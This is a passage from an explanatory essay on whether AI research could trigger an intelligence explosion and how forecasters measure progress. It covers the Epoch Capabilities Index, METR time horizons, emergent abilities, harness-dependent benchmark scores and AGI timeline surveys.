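After ten doublings, the same computers run 1,024 times as many researchers in every case. The example shows that growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and fades if $\lambda$ is smaller, without referring to intelligence.

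In the first case, the equation predicts an infinite number of researchers after 64 months. Forethought treats such predictions as a sign that the model will stop fitting reality before then, and doubts that anyone in the field takes them literally. The twentieth doubling would take about a week, and the thirtieth less than a day. But the researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. The time this takes is the generation time, and growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite gains can't add up to an infinite one. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a long time.

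Thorstad's strongest evidence against an explosion is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. This objection applies to any feedback loop, including one defined without reference to intelligence. But the model shows that progress can still speed up as ideas become harder to find, if the supply of researchers grows fast enough.

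Thorstad's own figures for computer chips illustrate this. While the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors rose about three-millionfold, assuming it doubled every two years. If the researchers had been programs whose number grew in proportion to the transistors, the supply of researchers would have grown far more than the need for them. But the programs might not have multiplied like that, and new factories would still have taken years to build and cost billions of dollars. Thorstad also points out that a single step that can't be sped up would hold back the whole process. So his figures don't rule out a feedback loop that speeds up, but bottlenecks may be the better argument against one.

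The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and his co-author Tom Davidson have answered Thorstad and other skeptics. They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one that is easier to defend, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong hypothesis with evidence about progress in machine learning and a growth model of their own. In the model, they assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

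That assumption is questionable. A thousand copies of one excellent researcher could work on a thousand different problems, but they would all have the same training and blind spots, whereas human colleagues often make progress by disagreeing. On the other hand, a company that hires a thousand more people will probably have to accept less talented ones, while every copy is as good as the original. If the shared blind spots matter more than the consistent talent, $\lambda$ is lower and the loop is weaker.

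### Which other abilities come along?

A loop like this produces more researchers of the same quality, so Forethought calls it a labor explosion, not an intelligence explosion. It may be a lower bound on what could happen, since the researchers could also work on making their successors better. Once quality changes, counting researchers is no longer enough. We could try to say how many old researchers equal one new one, but there may be no answer if the new one solves a problem that no number of old ones could.

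Having more AI researchers also doesn't guarantee that machines will get better at diplomacy, medicine or war. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and thinks it is an open question how well various abilities will correlate. Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But their developers wanted them to be good at many things, and the correlation could weaken if a feedback loop rewarded only skill at AI research.

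Chalmers's formal argument requires only a weak link between $G$ and $H$. For any level of $H$, some level of $G$ must be enough to ensure it, but that level of $G$ could be enormous. Suppose diplomatic skill rises by one point each time research ability grows tenfold. An explosion that made research ability a thousand times greater would then raise diplomatic skill by only three points.

He has a good reply, which is that $G$ doesn't have to correlate with $H$ directly, as long as systems with more $G$ are better at *creating* systems with $H$. An AI researcher who is a terrible diplomat may still know how to train a system that is a good one. This makes it more likely that an explosion in AI research would spread to other fields, at least where training data are available and results are easy to check. Where feedback is slow, as in diplomacy, a good designer might still have to wait years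 to find out whether a new system worked.

### AI-led research in 2026

Part of the loop already exists. Forethought gives examples of AI systems that write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems also already help produce better training data for their successors.

However, the share of research that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster the research gets done. Suppose AI took over a quarter of the work, measured in time, and did it instantly. The other three-quarters would take as long as before, so the research would go only 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to take over half of the work to double the pace this way. It could also help reach that pace by speeding up the parts that people still lead, but it would have to speed them up a good deal.

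Genewein and colleagues write that AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and that nobody knows when bottlenecks will slow this down. They estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold per year because of better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms. If abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, progress will be only linear, unless AI research itself speeds up. They recommend tracking how much AI research is automated, because even modest efforts could greatly improve forecasts.

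In the model, an explosion is under way when each doubling of research ability takes less time than the one before, without a matching increase in computing power or human staff. A single doubling of the pace of research would not show that the loop is strong enough for this, because a better tool can double the pace once without leading to any further speedup.

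## What do forecasters measure instead, and could it show a sudden leap?

A forecaster who hopes to notice an intelligence explosion early needs a measure of AI progress that can be updated every few months. Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score, so most forecasters rely on test results. Some combine many tests into an index, some estimate the longest task an AI system can complete, and some check systems against a list of human abilities.

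### One index from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because it can't separate weak models that all score close to zero or strong models that all score close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining easy and hard benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it uses 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one.

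Every model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and every benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a steep slope means scores change quickly around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

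| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39 percent | 25 percent |
| 145 | 49 percent | 48 percent |
| 150 | 59 percent | 72 percent |

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models.

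The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes two points by choice, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 2025 paper put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Percentage differences between scores are meaningless because they depend on these choices. GPT-5 scores 66 percent higher than GPT-4 on the 2025 scale and 19 percent higher on the current one.

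*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses scores of this kind as its example of an interval scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that the differences between scores are meaningful, because they depend on the S-shaped curve in the formula. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which Ho and colleagues also tried, fitted the data just as well. So we can't tell from the scores alone how far apart two models are.

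The index also assumes that one number can sum up a model. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and assume it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions explain 71 percent of the variation in scores on average. Some of the prediction errors reflect the distinctive strengths and weaknesses of Claude models. The index can also give a benchmark extra weight by accident. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it counts about twice as much.

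People are harder to place on the index than models are. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. Its version of the index rates every test-taker on four abilities instead of one.

### How long a task can an AI system finish?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed a scale with a natural unit. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR doesn't count the time the AI takes, so a system with a one-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for an hour.

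Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR designed 228 software tasks and timed engineers on them, usually with about four attempts per task. It averages the successful times, and for 29 percent of the tasks it uses an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then tries the tasks several times. If $p$ is its chance of completing a task that takes people $t$ minutes, METR fits the curve

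$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

For a system with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the right-hand side is zero when $t$ is 64, so its time horizon is 64 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80 percent success, which for this system would be about 9 minutes.

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian find that this holds well for METR's tasks as a whole, but those tasks all involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) stresses that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people took was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed.

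The times also depend on whom METR hires. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the recruited ones on tasks taken from METR's code. At that rate, a task that takes a recruit two hours could take a staff member 12 minutes.

### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems in ten areas based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory and speed. Each area is worth 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 about 57 percent.

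When the checklist is used as a pass mark, a system qualifies if it reaches the human standard in all ten areas. This doesn't assume a single dimension, because nobody has to decide how much mathematics counts relative to memory. The percentages do require that decision. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can mislead, because a system with 90 percent might be unable to store any new long-term memories, a problem that would force an employee to relearn the job every day.

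### The same progress on two scales

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). That is a 61-fold increase. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, but a 20 percent cut would still leave a 49-fold increase. Over the same period the Epoch index rose 24 points, from 125.8 to 150.

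The next table divides this rise into four equal steps on the index, assuming that each step multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The three models in the middle are imaginary.

| Model | ECI | Time horizon | Increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | |
| First imaginary model | 131.9 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Second imaginary model | 137.9 | 27 minutes | 18 minutes |
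| Third imaginary model | 144.0 | 77 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 minutes | 137 minutes |

If the models came out at regular intervals, a graph of the index would be a straight line and a graph of the minutes would curve steeply upward. The second imaginary model is halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the index, but only 11 percent of the way in minutes.

Real models come close to this pattern. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, explaining 85 percent of the variation. On their original scale, the horizon in minutes is roughly

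$$e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 for GPT-5. Lewis concludes that the two graphs are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

A forecast can therefore sound modest or dramatic depending on the scale. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that the best models of October 2028 would be ahead of those of late 2025 by about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The same projection converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks.

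Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a real zero. For this reason, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes most benchmark scores but objects less to time horizons. The statement that GPT-5 can complete tasks 61 times as long is meaningful, at least for METR's kind of task, and might matter to an employer who pays by the hour. But it doesn't mean that GPT-5 has 61 times the capability.

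Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to time horizon, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

He suggests that the exponential growth may have more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers 7 × 8 in a second, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem from a graduate mathematics course. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a machine that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

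Under a second explanation, longer time horizons are more meaningful because they reflect falling error rates. If any mistake ruins a long task, halving the error rate per action from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises the number of actions that a system can complete half the time from about 69 to about 138. Lower error rates are useful, but halving the error rate is not the same as doubling intelligence.

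Even equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. About half of the time horizon's doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in the flat range.

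### Which claims about a leap survive?

If two scales always rank models in the same order, as the index and the time horizon roughly do, some claims about progress are either true on both scales or false on both, while others depend on the choice of scale.

| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Yes |
| A model reached a certain level by a certain date | Yes |
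| Competitors needed ten months to catch up | Yes |
| Progress abruptly became twice as fast in a certain month | Yes, if the conversion between the scales is smooth |
| Progress has gradually been speeding up | No |
| This upgrade was a bigger leap than the last one | No |
| GPT-5 is 61 times as capable as GPT-4 | No |

Claims about dates survive because a change of scale relabels the levels without changing when a model reached them. The fourth claim is less obvious. If $x$ is a model's level on one scale and $y = f(x)$ is its level on the other, then

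$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

When progress on the first scale suddenly doubles in speed, $f'(x)$ is the same just before and just after, so progress on the second scale doubles in speed too. Over a longer period $f'(x)$ changes, so a gradual acceleration can appear on one scale but not on the other.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have leapt twice, and which leap was larger depends on how they are measured. The benchmark, from ARC Prize, puts systems into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In ARC Prize's published results, the best score was 0.5 percent at the launch in March 2026, 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September on ARC Prize's standard setup. The second rise is slightly larger in percentage points, 32.5 against 29.7. But the Epoch formula uses odds, and the first rise multiplied the odds of success by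 86, while the second multiplied them by 4.

This matters for the feedback loops that forecasters worry about, because in the simplest models those loops speed up gradually. Neither a benchmark score nor the Epoch index has a unit that would show that acceleration.

### Has there been a leap already?

Ho and colleagues searched their data for an abrupt change and found one in April 2024. Before then, the best models gained 0.35 units per year on the original scale. Afterward they gained 0.69, which is 1.95 times as fast. Growth in the time horizon may have sped up in the same year, from doubling every seven months to every four, or 1.75 times as fast. If the acceleration was real, we would expect similar factors on both scales.

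Lewis thinks both measures may share a flaw. The conversion from true capability to measured capability may have a kink, which would make steady progress seem to speed up as models passed it. Around 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and at about the same time benchmark designers began to release many tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. In the Epoch data, the newer benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the apparent acceleration comes roughly where models move from one set to the other.

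He calls his evidence "far from conclusive", and the newer benchmarks could be sharper for harmless reasons. But his objection means that the index and the time horizon are not independent evidence of the acceleration.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether this kind of analysis could detect a leap in progress. When the rate of progress doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. When the rate hadn't changed, it gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

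The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, which is close to the recent trend of about 14 points per year. Its rise on ARC-AGI-3 was far steeper. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

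That is the best candidate for a leap among these results, because arriving years ahead of a published forecast doesn't depend on the choice of scale. But Astra solved nearly all the tasks in their suite, so the estimate is rough, with a possible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The ability is also narrow. Models normally write out their reasoning, and a large gain without it doesn't necessarily mean an equally large gain with it.

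METR's main measure can't settle the question. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian say its chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. They add that longer tasks may not follow the same curve, so a future jump from 30 hours to 300 could be much easier or much harder than it looks.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Some researchers thought they had already seen sudden leaps within a single family of models. Small language models failed almost completely at certain tasks, such as multiplying numbers, but models above a certain size began to succeed. Researchers called these abilities emergent, and many people worried that a dangerous ability could appear with as little warning.

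In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jump often comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit has the same independent chance of being right, the model's expected score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

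| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 70 percent | 3 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent |

The first column improves steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many characters were wrong, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They could make abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks as well by choosing such rules.

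Some jumps come from the scoring, but later work found that smoother scoring doesn't make every ability easy to predict. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction had improved past a certain point, even with smoother scoring. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and others found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probability a model assigns to each wrong answer, and those probabilities don't change with scale in a simple way.

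The strict rule is often the one that matters in practice. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. If a cyberattack succeeds only when every step works, an AI system's success rate may rise abruptly even though its skill at each step has improved gradually. Forecasters can extrapolate the gradual improvement, but the people affected may still experience a leap. Other systems can be valuable even if they often fail. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with a system for scientific discovery, which could transform a field even if most of its ideas were wrong.

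### One model, several scores

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model was released: 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The 62.7 percent came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

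The rise from July's 30.2 percent to the 99.9 percent looks like a huge leap in six weeks, but more than half of it comes from the change of harness. The higher score is still real, since a customer who buys the whole package gets whatever it can do. But the two scores measure different things, so a graph of progress should use only one kind.

Time horizons also depend on the setup. METR published three different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not regard them as robust. So people need to check that the tasks, harness and scoring rules have stayed the same before they call a jump in a score a leap in intelligence.

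### When will AGI arrive, and what counts as AGI?

Forecasts of AGI avoid some of these difficulties because they name an event and a date. They need only a definition that lets people agree on whether the event has happened, not a scale. But the definitions differ widely. Besides OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, METR's *AGI* lists definitions that require \$100 billion in profits or 10 percent annual growth in the world economy. METR's own definition requires automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

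At the other extreme, "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme, requires only the performance of an unskilled person across a broad range of tasks, and ChatGPT already qualified.

The next table compares two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, as of July 2026, with a survey the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May. FRI asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

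| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes a typed Turing test, does well on two written tests and masters an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a longer Turing test and harder written tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
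| FRI experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

About as many people answered one Metaculus question as the other, on the same site, so the definitions probably explain most of the four-year gap between the forecasts. One definition also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which is a substantial addition.

The 18-year gap between the second Metaculus question and FRI's experts is harder to break down by cause. FRI's definition is much more demanding for office work, since AGI is delayed if people keep their lead in even one occupation, but it doesn't require a robot. The forecasters also differ, and FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The condition about 2100 also makes the gap look smaller than it is, because it excludes futures in which AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

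*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the definitions don't justify the 69-year gap.

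So different definitions could easily produce forecasts that differ by decades, but a gap between two forecasts isn't enough to show that definitions caused it. It would help to ask the same people about several definitions, or to ask optimists and pessimists about the same concrete event, such as an AI system completing a months-long research project without help. Forecasts of a concrete event would also be easier to check, since the forecasters would only have to agree on whether the project was finished.
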